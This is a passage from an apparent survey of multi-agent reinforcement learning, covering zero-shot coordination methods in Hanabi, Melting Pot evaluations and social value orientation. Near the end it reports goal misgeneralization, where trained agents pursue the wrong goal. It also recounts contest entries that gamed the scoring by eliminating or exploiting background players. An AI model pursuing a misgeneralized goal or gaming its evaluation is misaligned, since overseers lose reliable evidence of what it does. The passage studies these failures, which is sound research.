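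The self-play bot also wasn't a typical SAD agent. It scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in random seed, not far below the other-play agents' scores, but only 9.15 with people. Agents trained with the same code can share habits that people don't have. Hu and colleagues call high cross-play scores necessary for playing well with people, but in their results a high score wasn't sufficient.

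### Several best policies that don't fit together

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best rule for strangers, but they assume without saying so that only one policy maximizes the other-play objective. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false. They first formalized the problem as a "label-free coordination game". Each designer receives the same game with its labels randomly changed, trains a full team using a learning algorithm, and keeps one agent. The agents from the different designers then play together. The best algorithm earns the highest average return when every designer uses it.

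Their counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. The players get a reward of 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 for pulling different levers. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

With no shared labels, players can only choose at random in the first round, so their expected reward there is 0. Half the time they match. They then have something in common to build on, since both know which lever they pulled. They can both repeat it or both switch to the other one, and either rule earns 1 in the second round. If they failed to match, they choose at random again and earn 0 on average. Both rules therefore have an expected total of

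$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.5,$$

and Treutlein and colleagues prove that both are optimal under other-play.

The two rules don't work together. If an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they always pull different levers after a match, and their expected total is −0.5. An algorithm that learns each rule half the time averages 0 when agents from separate training runs are paired, while one that always learned the same rule would average 0.5. An algorithm that learns one rule in some runs and the other in the rest still satisfies the definition of other-play, so other-play isn't optimal in general. The relabelling can't prevent this because each agent keeps the same relabelling for the whole episode, so "the lever I pulled before" means the same thing whatever the levers are called.

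Adding a third lever solves the problem, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) show in *Expected Return Symmetries*. After a match, "switch" no longer identifies a single lever, so both players should repeat. After a mismatch, both can switch to the one lever neither has pulled. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, strangers score 1/3 on average in the first round and 1 in the second.

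Treutlein and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in Hanabi. Agents trained with SAD and other-play scored over 8 points lower with partners they hadn't trained with than with their own partners. This could be because their training runs found different best policies, rather than because training failed to find one.

### The repair and why it misses the point

A simple remedy is to break the tie in the same way every time. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function that assigns a number to each policy. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number.

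Their function uses a neural network with fixed random weights. The network converts the record of an episode into a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers over many episodes. For this to work without shared labels, the record must first be put into a standard form that numbers actions and observations in the order they appear. The scores then depend on patterns such as repeating or switching, not on the names of levers.

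The researchers proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination game, and that no designer gains by using a different method if the others use it. In each of two small games, they trained 320 policies in ten groups of 32 and selected one policy from each group. The selected policies' cross-play scores were close to the best possible.

They then reject their own solution as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because the random network is an arbitrary convention, and designers who can agree on one in advance might as well agree on how to play. A central authority could perhaps recommend such a network to everyone. A natural preference for simple policies could also break ties, and would favour repeating over switching. But some games don't have a sensible tie-break. In a variant where one player has an extra task in a third round, the optimal policies under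 other-play use that difference to decide who should change levers after a mismatch. Since the extra task has nothing to do with levers, this seems arbitrary, and it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random. Other-play doesn't learn the random policy because it earns less, so a tie-breaking function can't select it.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter problem, in which designers may agree on general ideas for a learning algorithm but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. I think the criticism is right, and it also affects how to read cross-play scores, because in most studies the "strangers" come from the same code run with different random seeds.

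Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much that matters. They used other-play to train 176 policies in Yokai, a cooperative benchmark game, with 22 versions of the program that differed in details such as network architecture, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. They dropped half of the versions for playing too poorly even with partners from the same version. In the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

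That is reassuring for other-play in this game. But one team chose all the variations and worked from a common base, which is a less demanding test than having separate groups write the program from a description. The same test could give different results with Hanabi or another algorithm.

### Learning the symmetries

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. The symmetries between colours in Hanabi are easy to spot, but a designer might miss some in a less familiar game. Muglich and colleagues let each designer's program learn relabellings, which they call expected return symmetries. Under their looser definition, a relabelling only has to turn optimal self-play policies into other optimal self-play policies, and doesn't have to leave the whole game unchanged.

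True symmetries also pass this test, so the new set includes the old one. The definition considers only policies that give every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher expected returns. Otherwise a mapping could qualify even if it were arbitrary in situations that good play never reaches.

In Hanabi, a program finds the symmetries as follows:

1. It trains six policies by self-play and then freezes them.
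2. It picks two actions to exchange, for example two different hints.
3. It trains a new network to relabel observations so that the frozen policies still score well when those two actions change places.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 64 pairs of actions and keeps the 11 mappings that best preserve the return.
5. It trains new agents by other-play with these mappings in place of the known symmetries.

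Each designer's program does all of this independently. Muglich and colleagues compared the results with ordinary self-play and with other-play based on all 120 reorderings of the colours:

| Training in Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With known colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The known symmetries helped less here than in 2020, when the researchers used a different learning algorithm. The learned symmetries nearly closed the gap, although the agents used only 11 of them. This suggests most of the remaining miscoordination came from conventions that don't depend on colour.

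The results in OvercookedV2, a game in which two agents prepare soups, were much less convincing. Mean cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so over 90% of the reduction in the gap between the two scores came from agents doing worse with their own partners. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because no fixed relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

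### A simpler way to avoid conventions

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that agents can sometimes learn to respect symmetries without relabelling or a list of symmetries. Many training programs include a small bonus for entropy, which increases as a policy spreads its probability more evenly over actions. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger and, after training, had each agent always take its most probable action.

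Their example is a game with three actions. If both players choose action 1, or both choose action 2, they earn 2. If one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, they lose 2. If either chooses action 3, they earn 1. Self-play settles on action 1 or action 2, which averages 0 among strangers. But against a partner that chooses all three equally often, action 1 earns only

$$\frac{2-2+1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

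on average, while action 3 earns 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps both agents unpredictable during training, so both learn to prefer action 3.

For a policy stored as a table, a sufficiently strong bonus provably makes training converge to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game. In Hanabi, ordinary independent PPO with a recurrent network and a bonus coefficient of 0.05 reportedly achieved almost perfect cross-play between seeds, better than all earlier specialized methods. Part of the problem those methods were designed to solve may therefore have come from a standard bonus coefficient that was too low.

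However, a high bonus isn't a general replacement for other-play. In the ten-lever game, if a partner pulls every lever equally often, a lever with a reward of 1 earns 0.1 on average and the odd lever earns 0.09. Unpredictable agents will therefore prefer the nine levers they can't tell apart, and agents that haven't trained together will still usually choose different ones. Forkel and colleagues also found that in Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree left the agents playing very badly.

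### Giving strangers something to agree on

Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary agreements, but it doesn't give them another way to choose between equal options. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) try to supply one. People facing such a choice often look at the thing they mean and watch where the other person is looking. The researchers' method, MATE, imitates this with attention maps, which record how much weight an agent's network gives to each part of an image.

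MATE adds two things to other-play. Each agent observes its partner's previous attention map, translated into the agent's own labels, and training moves the agent's attention toward the objects its partner will attend to next. An object detector identifies the relevant objects, which keeps agents from coordinating their attention on empty space.

In the Card Alignment Game, two agents have seven steps to deliberate and then privately choose one of five cards. They earn 1 if they choose the same card, which would happen 20% of the time if they chose at random. Self-play agents always matched their own partners but matched strangers only as often as chance, and other-play agents were at chance with both. MATE agents scored 0.872 with their own partners and 0.823 with strangers.

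The comparison with other-play is less informative than it looks, because agents in this game see their partners' pointing only through the attention map. Without the map, no method could have beaten chance with a stranger. Removing parts of MATE gives a more interesting result. Agents that received the map without the training on objects stayed at chance, and agents trained without other-play matched their own partners perfectly but not strangers. Agents therefore need both a communication channel and an incentive to use it in a way that strangers can follow.

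In Level-Based Foraging, where two agents have 50 steps to collect apples that neither can pick up alone, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, against 0.229 for ordinary self-play training. It also scored higher in self-play. In an OvercookedV2 layout where only one agent knows the recipe, MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for a high entropy bonus and 117 for other-play, but the OvercookedV2 scores varied too much between runs to rank the methods with confidence.

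Other-play had scored only 47 in that layout in earlier work. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in what the agents see. When each agent saw a map with fixed coordinates, it learned conventions about particular places, which relabelling the ingredients couldn't remove. Centring the view on the agent made such conventions harder to form. Other-play thus protects only against conventions based on features that its designer thought to relabel.

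Other-play also assumes that partners have trained to play with strangers. Many partners will instead have firm conventions, which an agent has to recognize during play. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relabelling for this purpose. It pairs a learning agent with a fixed set of trained partners and changes the agent's labels in each episode, so that the partners appear to follow many conventions. If one partner uses "blue" to mean "play", the agent also experiences partners that seem to use "red" or "green". This raised scores with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi by up to 17%.

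### What relabelling cannot do in a social dilemma

All these methods assume that the agents want the same outcome. The argument below about what happens without that assumption is derived from the definitions, not from published experimental results.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" for both players would be a symmetry only if mutual cooperation and mutual defection had the same payoffs. Their payoffs differ, so players can tell the actions apart without labels. Swapping the actions of only one player isn't a symmetry either, because a cooperator gets a lower payoff against a defector than against another cooperator.

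The same is true of every two-player social dilemma. Mutual cooperation always gives a player a higher reward than mutual defection, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" for both players would change the game. It also gives a higher reward than being the only cooperator, so swapping them for just one player would change the game too. That leaves only the relabelling that changes nothing, which makes other-play identical to self-play.

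If each agent trains on its own reward, defecting still earns it a higher reward whatever its partner does, so other-play leads to mutual defection for the same reason self-play does. Larger games such as Cleanup may have real symmetries, for example if the map is the same on both sides, but swapping left and right doesn't make cleaning the river more rewarding.

Giving both agents the sum of their rewards would produce cooperation, but the common reward would already solve the dilemma. Other-play would add no benefit because the game would have a single best outcome.

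Relabelling could still help cooperative agents coordinate with a newcomer. In Cleanup, agents that are all willing to cooperate must decide who cleans, and a team trained together may settle this by an arbitrary rule that a newcomer doesn't know. Where the players are interchangeable, other-play could randomly swap their roles in training so that no agent comes to depend on always being the one who eats, though this wouldn't make a selfish newcomer leave the apple field to clean.

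## Does learned cooperation survive new partners?

Agents that learn to cooperate with their training partners can fail to cooperate with new ones. In a game with a shared reward, such as Hanabi, new partners fail because they follow different conventions, and both receive the same low cross-play score. In a mixed-motive game, conventions may differ too, but a new partner may also gain by exploiting the agent.

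The agent can therefore cooperate too much or too little. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent trained only with cooperators may keep cooperating with a defector and earn 0 a round, instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. An agent trained only with defectors may defect against a partner that would have returned cooperation, and earn 1 a round instead of 3. Neither policy works well with both kinds of partner, so the agent has to work out during the game which kind it is playing with.

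### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a collection of games and ready-made strangers for testing this. Their example is a company that makes self-driving cars. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and they have to work in both cases. A test runs as follows:

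1. A research group trains a population of agents in one of the games, by any method it likes. These agents are the focal population.
2. The designers of the suite separately train other agents, the background population, which the research group may not use in training. They reward each background agent for a particular behaviour, and sometimes join several behaviours with a few lines of code. One such agent in Cleanup cleans only while others are cleaning.
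3. A scenario fills some places in the game with agents drawn at random from the focal population and the rest with background agents.
4. The agents play without any further training.
5. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

If $m$ focal agents take part and $R^i$ is the return of agent $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[R^i\big].$$

The group in the majority, whether focal agents or strangers, are the residents, and the other group are the visitors. When the focal agents are visitors, they have to fit in with whatever the residents do. The 2021 version also had a third kind of test, which filled every place with copies of a single focal agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

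*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the original suite from 21 games and more than 80 scenarios to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

### Two scenarios in Cleanup

In one scenario of Melting Pot's seven-player Cleanup, four focal agents play with three free-riders that eat apples and never clean the river. The focal agents have to do all the cleaning and still get enough of the apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the free-riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners get back to the field.

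A population with a fixed division of labour can easily fail here. Suppose training produced two agents that always clean and five that always eat. This works well in training, since apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. But the test draws each focal agent independently, so there is a $(5/7)^4$, or 26%, chance that none of the four is a cleaner, in which case the river fills with waste. The protocol is designed to penalize such specialists and favour agents that clean when nobody else does.

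In another scenario, three focal agents visit four altruists, which spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The focal agents do best by never cleaning, and this also gives the highest total reward because the altruists leave most of the apples to others. However, a selfish agent that never learned to clean would behave the same way, so a high score in this scenario alone does not show whether an agent can cooperate.

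### Which algorithms did well

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, an actor-critic method; V-MPO, a newer method that had done very well in single-agent tasks; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial version that learned from a common reward. To compare results across games, they rescaled the scores so that the worst agent in each scenario got 0 and the best got 1. The worst agent usually acted at random, and the best was usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on that scenario.

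V-MPO did best on average, but the three algorithms did about equally well in mixed-motive games. Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones overall, but in Cleanup only they did significantly better than random. In the Stag Hunt, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents earned about as much in training as their selfish counterparts, but their test scores were closer to random. The paper's explanation is that they had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

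Prosocial agents did raise the returns of the background agents on average, but the main score gives them no credit for this.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with more games, new scenarios and three training runs per game instead of one. A revised version of A3C moved from last to first, and OPRE came last. A3C probably improved because it now had a component for handling rewards of different sizes, which only V-MPO had used before. Prosocial agents still scored lower overall, but they did best in Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of Harvest and the Stag Hunt, which had been one of their weak games a year earlier. The researchers warn against treating the results as conclusive about any algorithm, and these changes support the warning.

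Results from Melting Pot games also don't always involve strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses four of the games to test a communication method, but gives all agents a common reward and leaves out the test scenarios.

### The public contest

In 2023, a public contest tested submitted agents on four Melting Pot games: Cleanup, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about planting berries, and Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls for reward and can eliminate one another. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that more than 600 people took part. The teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organizers ranked them on 51 others. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, 8 scored above the best earlier algorithm.

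The winning agents followed hand-written rules instead of learning. The team wrote separate rules for each game and refined them based on the agents' scores. In Cleanup, the agents first walked to a wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and they left to eat whenever they had seen enough other players in the river.

Under the rules for Territory: Rooms, agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They attacked any neighbour they could reach that didn't perform the same sequence, since it had to be a stranger. Private conventions make agents fail with strangers in Hanabi, but here they helped agents identify strangers as enemies. Trivedi and colleagues describe a recording of another such strategy, in which two focal agents kill the only background player and then divide the territory.

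The scoring rule made this worthwhile because background players' losses didn't lower a team's score. One team thought the ideal policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone only because they couldn't use images to distinguish the two groups.

High-scoring teams often left the background players with poor returns, and the problem was worst among teams with hand-written rules. The top two teams also owed their places to a few games and did very badly in others. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that top entries tended to score high in scenarios that required no cooperation.

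The contest showed that people could beat the earlier scores, but it is weak evidence that they did so by building more cooperative agents. The organizers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't planned for hand-written rules. They concluded that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the practice ones, and they recommend ranking teams on each game separately and using several measures of welfare.

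The follow-up, *The Concordia Contest*, replaced image-based games with a text-based environment for language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses the same environment to test whether such agents can find opportunities for mutual gain in unfamiliar social situations.

### A target for dividing rewards

One possible remedy is to train agents among partners with different motives, so that they meet both generous and selfish behaviour before the test. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) did this in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, using social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others.

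They express a division of rewards as an angle. If agent $i$ has a reward of $r_i$ and the others have $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the reward angle is

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it has as much as the others have on average, and at 90° it has nothing. Only the proportions matter, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same angle as rewards of 30 and 10. Each agent has a target angle $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$, its social value orientation, and loses reward for any departure from it:

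$$u_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\big|.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the target matters. As with inequity aversion, the angle uses rewards smoothed over time.

If an agent has a smoothed reward of 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18° (0.32 radians). An agent with a target of 45° (0.79 radians) is 0.46 radians away, so at $w = 0.2$ it loses 0.09 on that step. The table gives the loss for other reward divisions and targets, with angles in radians.

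| Target | Agent has 3, others 1 | Agent has 2, others 2 | Agent has 1, others 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° ("individualistic") | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 45° ("prosocial") | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90° ("altruistic") | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The labels are slightly misleading. An agent with a target of 0° loses reward when the others earn something, so it is not indifferent to them. An agent with a target of 90° is penalized unless it earns nothing while the others earn something.

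### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when its last apple is gone. Five agents drawn from the population played each episode. In each of 12 uniform populations per game, all agents had the same target. In each of 80 mixed populations, targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

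| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
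| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists earned the most reward in HarvestPatch, but a small group specialized in eating and collected nearly all of it, while most agents worked for the others and ate little. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned more than three times as much reward as uniform altruists and shared it far more equally.

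The researchers also compared the median agent's return, which a few rich agents can't raise. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. The researchers attribute the higher returns in mixed populations to diversity.

The design doesn't really establish that diversity helps, because the best mixed populations had an average target that no uniform population had. The two kinds of population shared only one average, 45°. At that average, mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, but the difference was well within the variation between runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. A uniform population at 75° might have done as well as the mixed one. The most direct evidence for diversity comes from HarvestPatch, where mixed populations with high targets tended to have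 a somewhat higher median return when their targets were more spread out. The researchers found no such effect in Cleanup.

Individual targets did affect behaviour in the one mixed population examined more closely for each game. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and more often went to the river while there were still apples to eat.

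These agents also played with a different group in each episode, which made it harder to rely on a fixed division of labour. But every partner came from the population they had trained with, so the experiment didn't test them with new partners from outside it.

### Training a selfish agent against varied partners

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, added that test. They used Melting Pot's two-player, token-collecting versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the five-player mushroom game. The experiment had three stages:

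1. The researchers trained agents with different orientations, from −15° (competitive) to 75° in the two-player games and 90° in the mushroom game, and then froze their weights.
2. They trained a new agent against this varied group. The new agent learned only from its own reward, so it learned a best response to the group, meaning the policy that earns it the most against them.
3. They froze the new agent and tested it with Melting Pot's background agents.

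For the first stage, they replaced the penalty with a weighted sum of the two rewards:

$$\hat r_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is now the agent's fixed orientation. At 0° the agent really is indifferent to the others, and at 45° it values both rewards equally. At −15°, it gives up some of its own reward to reduce theirs.

For comparison, the researchers trained other agents against groups of ordinary selfish learners. The table gives the test scores on Melting Pot's scale, which runs from 0 for the worst agent in each scenario to 1 for the best. The last column shows the scores of selfish learners that trained together.

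| Game | Trained against varied partners | Trained against selfish partners | Ordinary selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Varied partners raised scores in the Stag Hunt by only 0.02, and the scores come from three training runs without a measure of their variation. Varied partners lowered scores in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the mushroom game they made almost no difference, and ordinary selfish learners did better than either group. Adding earlier, less skilled versions of the partners to the training group raised mushroom scores considerably, but the selfish group still scored higher than the varied one (0.846 against 0.764).

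The agents' behaviour changed more than their scores. In the Stag Hunt, agents trained against selfish partners always took the safe option, while those trained against varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, agents trained against varied partners learned to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agents defected against everyone. Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to the varied partners, which either cooperated or defected regardless of what the other player did, so defection was the best response to all of them. Agents that trained against varied strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, described in the section on reciprocity, did learn to cooperate, but many of those strategies reacted to the previous round. Partners with different motives are therefore not enough in this game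 unless some of them also make their cooperation conditional.

### How the choice of strangers affects the score

The agents that defected against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma still scored between 0.70 and 0.78, so agents can score that high without cooperating.

A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the new partners. In this experiment, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose an agent interacts ten times with each partner. Some partners always cooperate, and the rest play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the agent defects once and then always defect. Melting Pot's test scenarios include both types.

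| Agent | Return with an unconditional cooperator | Return with a grim partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 50 | 14 |

If a fraction $g$ of the partners are grim, the defector averages $50 - 36g$. It beats the cooperator as long as $g$ is below 5/9, so a designer can reverse the ranking by changing the mix of partners. The mix also mattered in the Chicken experiment. Agents trained against varied partners did better with unconditional cooperators. But most of the test partners were more inclined to defect, which favoured the agents trained against selfish partners.

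The 0-to-1 scale can also mislead, because it depends on the other agents in the comparison. In the Cleanup scenario with three free-riders, the exploiter did no better than a random agent, which made all the other scores look too high. In Coins, the random agent's return was so negative that every trained agent appeared to do well, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents and saw that none had learned to cooperate.

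Measuring the strangers' returns would help. In the example above, an unconditional cooperator earns 30 with an agent that cooperates and nothing with one that defects. Leibo and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2021, but only as a secondary one, and the contest ranking didn't use it. The returns have to be read separately for each type of partner, because a low return can also be a sign that the agent can defend itself. For example, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a constant defector cuts that partner's return from 50 to 10.

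## What can behaviour tell us about a learned policy?

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might meet, but training and testing include only some of these situations, and many different policies behave identically in the ones included. To predict what a cooperating agent will do elsewhere, observers have to work out whether its behaviour depends on the other agents' rewards, the threat of a fine, or just the number of apples in view. For a trained network, "motive" can only mean this kind of dependence.

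### Three agents that leave the last apples

Much about a learned policy can remain unknown even when we can see how an agent behaves. In an invented example, three agents play Harvest, where a patch stays bare once an agent has eaten its last apple. All three leave the last apples alone.

- The first agent trained with a guilt penalty. Its network receives everyone's smoothed rewards, as in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, and it leaves a nearly empty patch when it is ahead of the others.
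- The second trained on its own reward, alongside an enforcer that fined it 50 for eating from nearly empty patches. It leaves such patches when another agent is close enough to fire.
- The third leaves any patch with fewer than three apples, out of habit, whatever the others are earning or doing.

If the agents were always ahead and always within range during training, nobody could tell them apart. To separate them, researchers can freeze the weights, so that the agents learn nothing new, and place each agent next to a last apple under changed circumstances:

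| Circumstances | Guilt | Fear of fines | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: agent ahead, others in range | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |
| Others' displayed rewards raised above the agent's | eats it | leaves it | leaves it |
| Others moved out of range | leaves it | eats it | leaves it |
| Both changes | eats it | eats it | leaves it |

Switching off the fining beam would not work as a test for the second agent because, with frozen weights, that agent would still avoid the apple whenever it saw another agent nearby. The guilt penalty also has no effect during the test, since rewards matter only while an agent is learning. The first agent's guilt remains only in how its network responds to its inputs.

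The third agent's behaviour in the table doesn't prove that it acts from habit, because a selfish agent that leaves apples so that they will regrow would behave the same way in all four rows. To distinguish the two, researchers could place each agent next to the last apple ten steps before the episode ends. An apple then has only a 5% chance of regrowing in time at an empty site with one apple nearby, so the selfish agent should eat the last apple before the end, provided its network can keep track of time.

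Trained agents have sometimes learned to depend on the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to collect a coin in an obstacle game. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent trained beside a co-player, a red expert bot that visited spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot, and then followed an "anti-expert" through the wrong order despite signs of negative reward.

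Researchers have to distinguish a failure like this from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as pursuing that goal in a particular setting, and notes that several goals may fit. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart. In the Harvest test, for example, an agent might leave the last apple because unfamiliar reward numbers have disrupted its network. Researchers could check this by repeating the test beside a full patch. If the agent eats there, it can still find and pick apples.

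### Labels depend on the measure

Researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperative even when they set motives aside. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues set thresholds on the number of shots an agent fires per step while both agents are in play, including misses. An agent that fires 30 times in 100 steps and always misses therefore counts as three times as aggressive as one that removes its rival with two shots in 20 steps, because their rates are 0.3 and 0.1.

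In Harvest, the same measure would count an envious agent that fines overharvesters as a defector, because the agent uses its beam a lot. Judged by how long the apples last, that agent makes the group sustainable. Neither measure is wrong, but whether "defectors" earn more or less in this game could depend on which one the researchers use.

A single label can also cover policies that work differently. In Wolfpack, the number of wolves at a capture doesn't show whether they hunted together from the start or one waited for the other. Leibo and colleagues point out that different ways of cooperating may require different amounts of coordination, so two policies with the same label might not work equally well with a new partner.

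The peaceful policies used to estimate payoffs in Gathering came from settings that gave agents little reason to fight. An agent may be peaceful there because it never learned to aim, or because it learned to fire only when apples are scarce. The average firing rate in the original setting doesn't distinguish these cases, but measuring the same policy's firing rate at several levels of scarcity would.

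Hughes and colleagues made their Schelling diagram for Harvest using cooperators that showed restraint only because the game stopped them from overharvesting. This was enough to compare the payoffs of restraint and overharvesting, but the cooperators' behaviour gives no evidence about how a learned policy would act without the restriction.

### Games that isolate guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues also built three small games that remove most of the competing explanations for generous or hostile behaviour. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, so they can't fine each other, get in each other's way or return a favour. One agent controls a button, which is the only way either can affect the other. An episode ends when all the apples are gone.

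The last column below uses Fehr and Schmidt's one-shot formula, with guilt coefficient $\beta$ and envy coefficient $\alpha$, and assumes that the agent can press the button at the best moment.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | When pressing raises utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | all in the left room | left agent sends its remaining apples to the right room | β > 0.5 |
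| Give | twice as many on the left | left agent adds apples on the right, at no cost to itself | β > 0 |
| Take | twice as many on the left | right agent removes the apples remaining on the left | α > 0 |

The threshold in Dictate is the level of guilt at which a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. In Give, closing the gap costs the left agent nothing, so any amount of guilt is enough. Together, the two games separate agents that are generous at their own expense from agents that are generous only when it is free. (The agents actually learned from running totals, which can make much smaller coefficients effective.)

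A selfish agent has no reason to press the button in any of the games, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly. Agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often in Give and Dictate, even though in Dictate this could only reduce their own supply of apples. Envious agents pressed it in Take, where doing so lowered the other agent's reward and gave them no extra apples. The guilty agents behaved similarly to people in the dictator game, a laboratory experiment in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger and most give between 10% and 50%.

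Since selfish learners faced the same buttons, the results are good evidence that the penalties caused the difference. They are weaker evidence of what the agents learned. If every episode of Dictate starts the same way, an agent can do well either by comparing rewards or by learning to press the button after a certain number of apples. Giving both rooms equal supplies would distinguish these policies, because an agent that compares rewards would have no reason to press the button.

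The games also can't reveal the motives of an agent already trained in Harvest. The agent has never seen a button, and training it to use one would change the policy that researchers want to understand.

### What Hanabi agents mean by a hint

In Hanabi, the card game in which players see only their partner's cards, Hu and colleagues looked for the conventions behind poor cross-play scores. They recorded 1,000 self-play games for each agent they examined and calculated

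$$P(a^i_t \mid a^j_{t-1}),$$

the probability that agent $i$ takes a certain action right after its partner $j$ takes another. The result is a table of actions and responses, called an action-response matrix. The researchers displayed the part that links hints about colours and ranks to playing or discarding each of the five cards in a player's hand. For each training method, they compared the agent that did best in cross-play with its worst partner.

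In one pair of agents trained by ordinary self-play, one gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". Its partner had learned to respond to that hint by playing its second card, which loses a life if the card doesn't fit. A cross-play score shows only that such a pair does badly, but the matrices show a disagreement that can explain why.

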